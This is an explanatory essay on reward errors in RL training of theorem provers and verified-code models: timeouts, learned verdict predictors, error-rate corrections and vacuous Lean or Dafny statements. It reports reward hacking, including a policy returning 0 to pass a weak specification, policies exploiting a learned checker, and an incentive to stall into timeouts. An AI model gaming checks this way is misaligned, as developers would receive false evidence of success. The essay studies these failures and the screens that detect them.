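Whether a proof passes a limit set in seconds also depends on the machine. A proof that takes 14 seconds to check on an idle computer will pass a 15-second limit, but may fail it when 63 other checks are running at the same time.

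Lean can limit the amount of work instead, by counting heartbeats. One heartbeat is a thousand small memory allocations, and the default limit is 200,000 heartbeats per command, where a theorem with its proof is one command. A proof uses about the same number however fast or busy the machine is, so anyone with the same version of Lean can reproduce the verdict. But a computation that allocates little memory can run for a long time within a small heartbeat limit, so most developers also set a time limit. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, by Milikic, Bamas and colleagues at EPFL, allowed 800,000 heartbeats in addition to a limit in seconds. Kim and Yun's sample prompt sets the heartbeat limit to zero, which turns it off and leaves only the time limit.

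When an ordinary proof times out because the machine is busy, the error is close to random and mostly slows learning. Timeouts caused by slow tactics are systematic errors, and the policy can learn to avoid those tactics. Setting the limit in heartbeats instead of seconds removes most of the random errors but not the systematic ones.

### How timeouts can teach the wrong style

Suppose a policy can prove theorems in two styles. The short style is correct 30% of the time and never times out. The long style is correct 50% of the time, but 45% of its correct proofs time out. If a timeout counts as a failure, the short style earns a reward in 30% of attempts and the long style in 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5%. Training therefore favours the short style, although the long style is correct more often.

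A policy that starts out using each style half the time is correct in 40% of its attempts and earns a reward in 28.75%. If training moves it entirely to the short style, its reward rate rises to 30% while its accuracy falls to 30%. The reward therefore meets the definition of a hackable proxy, even though the checker never accepts a wrong proof.

Training favours the short style because the false negatives all fall on the long style, not because of their overall rate. At the start, the checker fails to accept 28% of all correct proofs. If it failed to accept the same 28% at random, the short style would earn 21.6% and the long style 35.9%, and training would favour the long style, as it should. Training would still favour the long style if the checker failed to accept less than 40% of that style's correct proofs, so a modest change in the time limit can reverse what the policy learns.

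The policy lost almost nothing by dropping the formula marker in the planted-error experiment, but giving up long proofs does hurt it if some theorems need them. A policy could in principle write long proofs only for those theorems, but it uses the same parameters for all theorems, so a preference learned on one tends to carry over to others.

### How many timed-out proofs are correct?

In October 2026, Milikic and colleagues measured checking time while training a prover with 8 billion parameters. At every step, the prover wrote eight proofs for each of 128 theorems, and a pool of 64 Lean processes checked these 1,024 proofs, with a limit of 60 seconds per proof. Scoring a batch took about 420 of the 1,050 seconds in a training step. Adding more processes barely helped, because the batch had to wait for its slowest checks.

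In a sample of 24,576 attempts, 870 (3.5%) timed out. The researchers rechecked these with a 600-second limit. Lean finished checking 797 and accepted 463 of those (58.1%). The other 73 remained undecided, so between 53% and 62% of all 870 attempts were valid proofs.

Among the attempts that Lean initially finished checking, 63.9% were valid. A timeout was therefore only weak evidence that a proof was wrong, and giving a timed-out attempt zero reward was more often mistaken than right. Still, the 463 rescued proofs are only about 3% of all correct proofs in the sample. If these errors were random, they would hardly affect training. They could do serious harm only if they were concentrated on proofs of a certain kind, as in the example of the two styles.

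To test the effect of a tighter time limit, Milikic and colleagues trained the same prover with limits of 60 and 13 seconds. They also trained it with a hybrid reward, which used Lean's result when Lean finished in time and a learned model's prediction when it didn't. They tested each version on miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems written in Lean. Lean checked all final proofs with a limit of 180 seconds, so no version had the advantage of being tested under its training limit.

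| Source of the reward | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 32 attempts | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8% | 72.8% | |
| Lean, 60 seconds | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 s |
| Lean, 13 seconds | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 s |
| Lean and predicted verdicts | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 s |
| Predicted verdicts only | 59.0% | 70.7% | not reported |

The shorter limit lowered the score by 2.6 points in the one-attempt test and by 1.6 points in the 32-attempt test, where a problem counts as solved if any of the 32 proofs passes. The 32-attempt score fell below its starting value in both runs that used Lean alone, which suggests that training made the prover more reliable on familiar kinds of proof but narrowed the range of proofs it could find. A 13-second limit could plausibly worsen this narrowing by removing the reward for slow proofs. However, the researchers didn't compare proof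 styles, and they trained only one prover at each limit. When they repeated the hybrid run with a different random seed, its one-attempt score changed by 0.5 points, so the 2.6-point gap is probably not due to chance.

All the runs included a penalty of 0.02 for a timeout, and even a penalty this small can matter. Suppose seven of eight attempts are wrong and the eighth is correct but times out. If a timeout scores zero, all eight rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing. If it scores −0.02, the standard deviation of the rewards is only 0.0066. GRPO divides by this, so the correct proof gets an advantage of −2.65 and each wrong proof gets +0.38. A penalty of 1 would have given the same advantages. In groups where some attempts pass, the penalty has almost no effect, so it mainly affects the theorems that the policy finds hardest.

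### When a shorter limit seemed to help

Kim and Yun got a different result in June 2026. They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover with time limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit was the worst because even fairly simple proofs often took longer, so too few attempts earned a reward. The 15-second limit was the best overall, and limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes beat 30.

They hypothesize that a short time limit rejects overly complicated proofs and so pushes the policy towards concise, standard ones, which then work better on new theorems. Part of this is plausible. Their prover wrote Lean code directly, without reasoning first, and they report that its longer outputs were both slower to check and more likely to contain errors. The longer of the two styles was therefore also the less accurate, so a limit that discourages it does little damage.

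If long proofs are wrong more often, they already earn less under a 30-second limit, so training would move away from them anyway and a shorter limit would only speed up the change. A better final result would require some further effect, such as the shorter limit steering the policy away from long proofs that are correct but teach it habits that don't carry over. The experiment doesn't isolate such an effect.

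A time limit also doesn't limit proof length, since one line of Lean can start a search that takes a minute and a hundred simple lines can pass in a second. A direct test would recheck all the proofs from the provers trained at each limit, this time with a generous limit, and compare the length and checking time of the correct ones. If the hypothesis is right, the prover trained at 15 seconds should still be ahead. Losing its lead would mean it had only learned to finish within the limit.

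Kim and Yun penalized each tactic in a rejected proof, by 0.05 before the first error and 0.1 from the error onwards. Every tactic in a proof that timed out got zero. Running out of time was therefore the mildest way to fail, and changing the time limit changed how many penalties the policy received as well as which proofs could earn a reward.

Shorter limits beat 30 seconds only in some of the tests, and ruling out chance would require repeated training runs. The conflict with Milikic and colleagues may also be smaller than it looks, because Kim and Yun capped each output at 1,024 tokens, compared with 30,720 for the EPFL prover. A limit of about 15 seconds may reject few useful proofs from a prover that can write only short ones, but many from a prover that can write long ones.

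### Predicting the verdict instead of waiting for it

The hybrid reward in the EPFL experiment used two language models trained on 4.84 million labelled examples to predict Lean's verdicts. The first reads a proof and answers true or false. The second copies the proof and inserts the goal states and error messages it predicts Lean would produce. The system accepts a proof only if both models do. On a test set of 68,932 proofs from three public provers, its verdicts matched Lean's 87.8% of the time.

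During training, Lean and the two models ran on each batch at the same time. The models finished after about 90 seconds, when Lean had finished checking about 43% of the proofs. The harness kept Lean's results for those proofs, cancelled the remaining checks and used the models' predictions instead. This cut the time per step by 31% with almost no loss in the final scores.

The two models together accepted 371 (80.1%) of the 463 valid proofs that had timed out, so prediction can recover most of the rewards otherwise lost to timeouts. It also introduces false positives, which Lean alone had rarely produced. In the same sample of attempts, the models accepted 11.6% of the proofs that Lean had rejected.

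The policy was now training against the predictions, and the prediction errors grew. Milikic and colleagues compared the full system with two weaker predictors. One used only the true-or-false model, with a stricter threshold, and the other used ModernBERT, a much smaller network with 395 million parameters. They continued each run to 250 steps and measured the share of wrong proofs the predictor accepted along the way. The last column gives the one-attempt score on miniF2F after about 170 steps, compared with 53.8% before training.

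| Predictor | Wrong proofs accepted, step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% | 62.2% |
| True-or-false model only | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% | 57.6% |
| ModernBERT | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 48.4% |

ModernBERT was nearly useless from the start, and training with it made the prover worse. The true-or-false model is the clearer case of exploitation, because its error rate doubled as the policy trained against it. The full system got worse too, but most of its decline came before step 125. These rates cover all the wrong proofs in a batch, including those whose reward came from Lean, so they don't show exactly how many false rewards the policy received.

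Using Lean for some of the verdicts seems to have limited how much the policy could fool the predictor. When the researchers used the same two models without Lean, the final one-attempt score was 3.2 points lower. The hybrid reward thus works best when the predictor replaces only some of Lean's checks and is good enough that the policy can't easily fool it.

Training the two models took about 730 GPU-hours, and the hybrid reward saved about 130 GPU-hours per run, so a developer would need roughly six runs to make up for the training. A laboratory with many more CPUs could run more Lean checks in parallel, so it would gain less from the hybrid reward.

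### Four ways to score a timeout

A developer can count a timeout as a failure, leave the attempt out of the update, run the check again with more time, or use a predicted verdict. The table shows each choice applied to the example of the two styles, assuming that wrong proofs never time out. The success rates for the retry and the prediction come from the EPFL audit, where 91.6% of timeouts were resolved with 600 seconds and the two models accepted 80.1% of valid proofs.

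| Treatment of a timeout | Short style earns | Long style earns | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 30% | 27.5% | Against slow proofs |
| Exclusion | 30% | 35.5% | Slow proofs earn no credit, and stalling costs nothing |
| Retry with more time | 30% | 48.1% | Against the slowest proofs |
| Predicted verdict | 30% | 45.5% | Towards errors the predictor accepts |

**Failure** is the simplest choice, but it is the only one of the four that ranks the styles wrongly here. It does encourage proofs that are quick to check, which developers may want for its own sake, and no attempt can gain from being slow.

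**Exclusion** sets the advantage of a timed-out attempt to zero and computes the group's mean from the rest. The long style then earns 27.5 rewards per 77.5 counted attempts, or 35.5%, and comes out ahead. But its slow correct proofs still don't become more likely, because the update leaves them out.

The larger risk of excluding timeouts is that it gives the policy an incentive to run out of time rather than be wrong. In a group where some attempts pass, a wrong proof gets a negative advantage and a timeout gets zero. Suppose 30% of the policy's proofs are correct, and it learns to make half of the wrong ones time out by adding a very slow tactic. Its pass rate among the remaining attempts rises from 30% to 46%, although it proves no more theorems. A developer who excludes timeouts therefore has to track how often they occur.

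The closest evidence on excluding outputs from the update comes from those that hit the length limit before they finish. Gupta and Joshi report that penalising such outputs adds noise to the reward. Excluding them helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

**A retry** with more time leaves the least bias of the four options but causes delay. In the EPFL sample, about 36 proofs in each batch of 1,024 timed out, and about three of those were still unfinished after 600 seconds. Waiting for all of them would add about ten minutes to each training step, which usually takes 17 and a half minutes. A retry with the same limit takes much less time, but it mainly helps proofs that failed because the machine was busy.

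To reduce the compute needed, a developer could recheck a random tenth of the proofs that time out, with a much larger time limit, and give each verdict ten times the usual weight. On average this gives the same result as rechecking all of them, but each update is noisier because it depends on a few heavily weighted proofs.

**A predicted verdict** is fast, but the predictor can be wrong. If it judges only the proofs that time out, far fewer attempts depend on it than in the hybrid reward. But if the policy can produce wrong proofs that the predictor accepts, this setup rewards making them slow enough to time out, because Lean would reject them if it finished. Rechecking some of these proofs in Lean later, with a longer time limit, would show whether this is happening.

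All four options assume that a proof either passes or fails as a whole. In verified programming, the reward can give partial credit. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward the policy for the weighted share of proof obligations (the separate facts that the verifier must establish) that its program meets, and add a large bonus if the verifier proves everything.

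Suppose a program has two postconditions, which say what must be true when it ends, and four safety conditions. The postconditions as a group have a weight of 1, and the safety conditions have a weight of 0.5. If the verifier proves everything except one postcondition, the score is (1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 4/4)/1.5, or 0.67. If a timeout on one obligation loses only the credit for that obligation, a correct program keeps most of this partial score, although it still loses the bonus. On one benchmark of Dafny programs, the graded reward led to a final success rate of 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for a pass-or-fail reward. The advantage comes more from giving credit to attempts that fall just short than from handling timeouts, but the grading reduces the penalty for both.

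### Correct answers in an unexpected form

When a checker rejects a correct answer to an ordinary mathematics problem, the usual reason is the answer's form rather than a timeout. A checker may reject 12/36 when the answer key has 1/3, or an inequality when the key has the same range in interval notation.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models judged each one again, and both agreed that 38.5% were correct. The researchers read 200 of these and found one mistake. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were ordinary words in the answer, formatting and differences in notation. Because the 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers only, the false-negative rate as defined earlier could be much lower.

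How often a checker rejects correct work depends heavily on its settings. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on rewritten answers that were certain to be equivalent to the key. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient accepted 95.2%.

The damage to training is greatest on hard problems. Early in one run, the checker found no correct answer in the group of attempts for about 50% of problems, while the language models put the true figure at 35%. That leaves about 15% of problems that the policy had solved at least once but learned nothing from, because every attempt in the group received the same zero.

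To repair this, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, also called TinyV, to recheck only the answers that the rules had rejected, which keeps the overhead to 6%. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average final score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, made up of problems the researchers had chosen because their answers are hard to check, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. On the other three, the changes were between −1.2 and +1.0 points. The training problems were also ones that the rules were known to misjudge, so the gain would probably be smaller with a typical training set.

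A repair that applies only to rejections can lower the false negative rate, but it cannot lower the false positive rate and may well raise it. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. The EPFL experiment showed that this rate can also rise once a policy trains against the model.

A checker can also reject a correct formal proof. The harness at EPFL compares the printed text of the theorem with the text it expects, so it may reject a proof only because a variable has a different name. The verdict can depend on the version of Lean too. When the researchers checked 23,092 proofs with two versions, the verdicts differed on 259, and in 247 of those the newer version rejected a proof that the older one had accepted. Such a proof is still sound mathematics, but a harness built on the newer version will give it no reward.

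### Correcting the reward for a known error rate

A developer who knows how often the checker errs can use arithmetic to cancel the average effect of those errors without changing the checker. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this.

The backward correction replaces each reward r with

(r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

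If a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the corrected reward is 0.95/0.75 = 1.27 for an accepted answer and −0.05/0.75 = −0.07 for a rejected one. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.27 − 0.2 × 0.07, which is 1. A wrong answer passes 5% of the time, and its average reward is 0, so both averages match the rewards a perfect checker would give.

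The correction divides by J, Youden's index, which is small when the checker is poor, so a poor checker amplifies the random variation in the rewards along with the signal. GRPO's advantage formula also cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards, so the correction has to come after that step, as Gupta and Joshi note.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It weights each attempt so that, on average, the update points in the right direction. One simple choice is to give each accepted answer a weight of +FNR and each rejected one a weight of −(1 − FNR), which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. A correct answer then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, while a wrong one has 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.95 × 0.8 = −0.75. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, correct answers become more likely.

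To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rules rejected (about 10%, according to Gupta and Joshi). In a test where the false negatives depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With a real rule-based checker, it raised scores by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* presents a related method that also estimates the error rates first. Gupta and Joshi report that this method raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points.

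These methods assume random errors and can fail when the errors are systematic. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction didn't help against answer keys that repeated the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates, and nobody has tested either correction from Cai and colleagues against false positives that a policy can exploit.

Timeouts also break the assumption. In the example of the two styles, the policy starts with an overall false-negative rate of 28%. The backward correction divides every reward by 0.72, so the short style earns 41.7% and the long style 38.2%. Both rewards rise, but the short style still earns more. Using a separate rate for each style would fix this, because dividing the long style's 27.5% by 0.55 gives its true accuracy of 50%. But to learn that rate, a developer would have to rerun some of the timed-out proofs with a much longer limit.

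## How can a valid proof of a given statement be worth nothing?

When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is true. But if the statement is weaker than the problem its author intended, the policy can earn a full reward without solving that problem. A longer time limit or a correction for the checker's error rate doesn't help, because the checker made no error. In the cases below, people or a translation model wrote the statements before training began, and the policy could not change them.

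### Four ways to make a problem too easy

A school exercise asks for the smallest value of x + 1/x over all positive real numbers x, and for the x at which it occurs. The answer is 2, at x = 1. A translation into Lean can lose the point of the exercise in at least four ways:

| Defect | Formal statement | Cheap proof |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial conclusion | If x > 0, then x + 1/x ≥ 0 | A sum of positive numbers is positive |
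| Contradictory assumptions | If every real number is positive, then x + 1/x ≥ 2 | −1 isn't positive, so the assumption is false and anything follows |
| Missing part | If x > 0, then x + 1/x ≥ 2 | Rearrange (x − 1)² ≥ 0 and ignore where the minimum occurs |
| Leaked answer | The smallest value is 2, at x = 1 | Confirm the given answer instead of finding it |

The statement that assumes every real number is positive is vacuous, meaning that it holds because its assumption is false. In Lean, as in ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover can prove the statement without reasoning about x + 1/x.

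Published benchmarks contain longer versions of these mistakes. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) give two examples from miniF2F in which part of the problem is missing. A 1983 olympiad problem requires a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and the cases of equality, but several versions of the benchmark include only the inequality. A 1981 problem defines a function f and requires the value of f(4, 1981), but the Lean statement requires only a rule for getting from each f(4, y) to the next.

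A missing part or a leaked answer isn't always a serious fault. The 1983 inequality is still hard to prove without the equality cases, and a designer who wants practice in proving answers rather than finding them may include the answer on purpose. But a statement with contradictory assumptions or a trivial conclusion offers almost no practice.

### Statements that nobody can prove

Mistranslation can also make a problem impossible. In one problem from the FormalMath benchmark, the task is to show that M is a proper subset of N. M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and M contains the same numbers except 1.

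The Lean statement uses natural numbers, where Lean replaces any negative difference with 0. For b = 1, 2 and 3, the difference b² − 4b should be −3, −4 and −3, but Lean computes 0 each time, so b² − 4b + 5 equals 5. N therefore lacks both 1 and 2 in Lean, which makes M the larger set and the statement false.

Such statements lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems whose statements were provably faulty, and two open provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, the provers solved three and two, respectively. Weak statements raise the score. When the researchers replaced the weakened statements in the ProofNet benchmark with corrected ones, pass rates fell. Both faults can occur in one benchmark and partly cancel out, so its total score may look reasonable even when many of its items are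 wrong.

In training, weak statements do more harm than unprovable ones, so the two faults don't cancel. Every attempt at an unprovable statement scores 0, so under GRPO the policy learns nothing from it and the developer loses only computing time. Attempts at a weak statement do earn rewards, and the policy learns whatever produced them.

### Vacuous passes in hardware verification

Hardware engineers ran into the problem of contradictory assumptions decades ago. They use model checkers, which are programs that test whether a design has a given property in every state it can reach. Suppose the property is that every request is eventually acknowledged. If a mistake in the set-up prevents all requests, the design passes even if its acknowledgement circuit is broken.

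*Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997) defines a property as passing vacuously if it holds and one could replace some part of it with any other formula without changing the result. In the example, one could replace "acknowledged" with anything. To test this, it is enough to replace "acknowledged" with something impossible. If the checker still confirms that an impossible event follows every request, there are no requests.

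Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment (the assumptions about the design's inputs).

Later researchers were more cautious. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened, and they write that such properties "often" signal a problem. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. They also warn that the more demanding definitions of vacuity can leave an engineer waiting a long time for results of no interest. A vacuous pass is therefore a good reason to look at a statement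 again, but it doesn't prove that the statement is wrong.

### An audit of Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for similar faults in 13 released variants of five Lean benchmarks, with 10,318 statements in total. Their checkers are small Lean programs that look for risky patterns. For example, Lean defines a/0 as 0, so a careless division can change what a statement means. When a statement divides by b, one checker tries to prove from the statement's assumptions that b isn't 0, and reports a finding if it can't. Other checkers look for specific numbers that refute the statement, or try to derive a contradiction from its assumptions.

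The search produced 4,833 findings. In 398 of them, the checker could certify mechanically that something was wrong. Of these, 208 came from ProverBench, where the checkers found 199 axioms. An axiom in a benchmark file is a statement asserted without proof, and any prover can then cite it.

Dividing the 4,833 findings by the 10,318 statements gives 47%, but this isn't the share of faulty statements, because one statement can trigger several checkers and appear in several variants. miniF2F appears seven times, and two of those variants contain exactly the same statements, so their 74 findings count twice. Many findings are also false alarms. The researchers labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 13 of them (24%) harmless.

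The 398 certified faults don't give an error rate either. They include the same duplicates, and the checkers can't detect omissions such as forgotten equality cases because they can't compare a statement with the original problem.

### An olympiad problem with impossible assumptions

One vacuous statement came from a problem on the 2011 olympiad shortlist. The problem concerns an infinite word of the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N > 2ⁿ. A finite word U is called ubiquitous if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in the infinite word. The task is to prove that at least n ubiquitous words exist.

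An early version of the CombiBench benchmark expressed "minimal period" by assuming that no natural number N′ smaller than N is a period. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. A model found the following proof:

1. Since n is at least 1, 2ⁿ is at least 2, so N is at least 3.
2. The number 0 is therefore smaller than N, so by assumption 0 is not a period.
3. But shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period.
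4. This is a contradiction, so there are at least n ubiquitous words.

The proof is valid, but it never uses the definition of a ubiquitous word. The fix is to assume only that no N′ between 0 and N, excluding 0 itself, is a period. The benchmark has since been corrected. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that Lean's type checker can't detect this kind of fault because the faulty statement is well formed.

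This trick works on one statement, but a policy in training may find one that works on many.

### A policy that learned to return zero

Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), describes a training run in which this seems to have happened. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write verified programs in Dafny, using ordinary programming problems from the APPS collection that others had translated into Dafny specifications. Tan used 618 tasks for training and held out 265 for testing. The model wrote eight programs per training task and was trained without a KL penalty.

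The reward had three levels:

- 1.0 if the program built and Dafny verified it;
- 0.1 if the program built but Dafny didn't verify it;
- 0 otherwise.

The harness also compared the specification before and after the policy's attempt, and gave a reward of 0 if the policy had changed it or used a command that switches verification off.

The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430, then fell to 0.539 by step 500. The average reward on training tasks had reached 0.752 by then, which suggests overfitting. These averages include the partial credit, so 0.581 means that Dafny verified between 53% and 58% of the programs, depending on how many of the others built.

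Tan then read the outputs that the software had logged at every test for five held-out tasks. The verified programs were mostly very short, and during training they converged on a few templates. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the specification required only that the result be at least 0, and the policy's program was a single line that returned 0. Dafny correctly verified the program, but it doesn't solve the problem.

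In another task, the program had to compute the remaining area of a farm with sides a and b. The specification defined a helper function, RemainingFarmArea, as ab − a − b + 1 and required the program's result to equal the helper's. The policy wrote a program that just called the helper.

Tan classes both programs as specification hacking, but the one that returns 0 is wrong, whereas the one that calls the helper always returns the correct area. The helper call is a false positive only if the policy is meant to learn to work out the algorithm itself. A developer who just wants correct software would accept that program, although it would be poor training material.

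The policy also drifted towards programs that built but didn't verify. Like the small timeout penalty in the EPFL experiment, the 0.1 reward for building has its full effect on tasks where no attempt succeeds. If none of the eight programs verifies and four of them build, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, just as if the four had verified. If one program verifies and the other seven only build, those seven get an advantage of −0.38.

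### Why a stricter success measure missed the problem

Tan defines strict success as a program that verifies, keeps the intended specification and uses no forbidden command. The hack rate is the share of verified programs that fail this stricter test:

hack rate = P(not a strict success | Dafny verifies the program)

The hack rate rises when a policy tampers with a specification, for example by replacing the requirement "the output is sorted" with "true". The program that returns 0 would not raise it, because that program leaves the specification unchanged and uses no forbidden command. The helper call would not raise it either. The specifications in these tasks were weak from the start, so the hack rate could have been zero even with everything Tan found in the logs.

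Five tasks are too few to show how much of the reward came from such shortcuts, but Tan's next step gives a rough idea. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 Dafny tasks from the wider benchmark on difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the problem, and how much of the solution the specification leaked. Tan kept the 1,149 tasks with acceptable ratings. These included only 196 of the 677 tasks derived from APPS (29%), compared with 58% of the tasks from other sources. By one language model's ratings, then, the APPS tasks used in the first run were unusually poor.

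| Run | Measure | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 7B model | Average reward, one attempt | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered tasks, 7B model | Average reward, one attempt | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| Filtered tasks, 30B model | Share verified within four attempts | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

With the filtered tasks, the reward was much lower. It peaked at step 120 and had lost more than half its value by step 150. The training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. The final average of 0.097 may not reflect any verified programs, since a policy whose programs nearly all built but never verified would score about the same.

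The difference between the first two runs doesn't measure how much the policy had been cheating. The filter removed easy tasks as well as faulty ones, the new tasks came from more sources, and the policy had to write its answers in a different format.

Filtering also made it harder to learn at all. If each program has a probability p of verifying, a group of K programs contains both successes and failures with probability

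1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

With K = 8, this probability is over 99% when p is 0.5, but only 15% when p is 0.02. The weak specifications had supplied many of the easy successes that a 7B model needed to start learning. Tan concludes that "the data distribution is part of the reward function."

In the third run, a larger model received Dafny's error messages and could try each task up to four times. It did much better, but the model, reward and number of attempts had all changed, so it is impossible to say why. It rarely used the error messages to repair a program. Of the 90 successes on held-out tasks in the logs, 87 came on the first try.

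The shortcuts fit Li and colleagues' hypothesis that training tends to amplify a loophole shared by many tasks. A program can return a constant on any task with a weak enough specification, or call a helper on any task where the helper gives away the answer. But Tan's experiment wasn't designed to test this hypothesis and didn't measure how many tasks shared each shortcut.

### Trying to prove False

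Before training, developers can screen statements for contradictory assumptions. They keep the assumptions, replace the conclusion with False and run a prover on the result. If it finds a proof, the assumptions are contradictory. Hardware engineers do the same kind of test when they replace "acknowledged" with something impossible.

Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) used this screen in *DeepSeek-Prover*, where a language model translated 869,659 competition problems into Lean. One translation assumed that z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1 for every complex number z. Setting z = 1 gives 1 = −1, so the prover derived False in one line, and the researchers discarded the statement.

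If the prover fails, the assumptions may still contain a contradiction that is too hard for it to find. No program can find every contradiction, for the same reason that no limit on proof length is safe. The screen also raises false alarms about impossibility theorems, because their assumptions are meant to be contradictory. For instance, the usual way to state that √2 is irrational is to assume p² = 2q² for positive whole numbers p and q and ask for a proof of False.

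Another example from Xin and colleagues shows that repairing a vacuous statement can be as hard as finding it. The translation assumed that a certain determinant had the same value D for all non-zero a, b and c, and asked for a proof that D² = 154. The determinant equals −a + 25b − 11c, which varies, so the assumption is false. Their proposed correction defines D as the determinant for the given a, b and c. But if all three are 1, D is 13 and D² is 169, so the corrected statement is false.

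### Trying to prove the opposite

A prover can also try to show that a statement is false. Xin and colleagues found that at least 20% of the 712,073 statements that passed their filters were incorrect. To avoid wasting time on these, they searched for a proof and a disproof in parallel and stopped as soon as either search succeeded.

Whether a prover can disprove a false statement can depend on what it negates. Xin and colleagues kept the assumptions and negated the conclusion. Consider the statement that n² > n for every natural number n, which fails for 0 and 1. Negating the conclusion gives the statement that n² ≤ n for every n, which is also false, so the prover can't prove either one. If it negates the whole statement instead, it needs only one counterexample.

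Negating only the conclusion has another weakness, because a prover can derive both the conclusion and its negation from contradictory assumptions. A proof of the negation therefore doesn't show that the original is unprovable, although Xin and colleagues suppose it does. Finding both proofs would be a good test for contradictory assumptions, but stopping after the first one rules this out.

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) negate the whole statement. Their system, h1, lets a language model work on a Lean proof for as long as the budget allows. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 236 conjectures listed as open and settled eight. The model also found short disproofs of several others, which revealed that they had been mistranslated. One of these was the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional spaces that Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s. The Lean version was false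 because it lacked a hypothesis.

For formulas that a computer can evaluate, trying some numbers takes less work. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) translate each suitable Lean statement into a numerical calculation and test it at sample points. On one set of graduate-level problems, this flagged 76 statements with no false alarms. In some cases, the Lean translation was faithful and the original problem was wrong. Sampling can miss a statement that fails only at a few isolated points.

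Disproofs and counterexamples reveal only false statements. A vacuous statement is true, as is one with a trivial conclusion, so both pass this screen.

### Trying the simplest tactics

A developer can check for trivial conclusions by running a few standard tactics without guidance. The tactic `rfl` proves equations that hold by definition, and `simp` simplifies a goal using facts from Lean's library. If either finishes the proof, the statement may be too weak.

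The statement may also just be easy to prove. Lean's simp proves that n + 0 = n. That statement expresses exactly what its author intended, and larger proofs depend on such facts. Difficulty also changes with the tools, since a statement can become provable in one line when someone adds the right fact to the library.

Mei and Douglas ran a vacuity check on two sets of problems without finished proofs, where it could use only simple tactics. It flagged 27 statements, 13 of them false alarms. Discarding all of these easy statements would have thrown out about as many good ones as bad.

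Easy statements are particularly useful early in training, when they may be the only ones a weak policy can prove. A hard statement also isn't necessarily a good one. The 1983 triangle inequality would easily pass the simple-tactics screen, although half the problem is missing. The screen would also miss a trivial conclusion whose proof takes a few more steps than simp can manage.

Xin and colleagues looked for overly simple statements by having a language model rate each one from "excellent" to "poor", and they dropped those with the two lowest grades. A model trained on proofs of highly rated statements solved 42.6% of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 38.1% for one trained on the same amount of low-rated data. This shows that the ratings were useful, but not that they identified faulty translations. The researchers told the rating model to assess qualities such as depth, innovation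 and relevance to current research, and didn't show it the original problem.

### Replacing the goal after the proof is found

Some contradictions are too deep for a prover that is looking for False, but a policy may still come across them while trying to prove the theorem. Mei and Douglas therefore test the finished proof as well:

1. Take a statement and a proof that Lean has accepted.
2. Replace the conclusion with VacQ, an opaque claim about which Lean knows nothing.
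3. Run the same proof again.

If Lean still accepts it, the proof doesn't depend on the conclusion and most likely derives a contradiction from the assumptions. The proof about ubiquitous words would fail this test because its four steps also prove VacQ.

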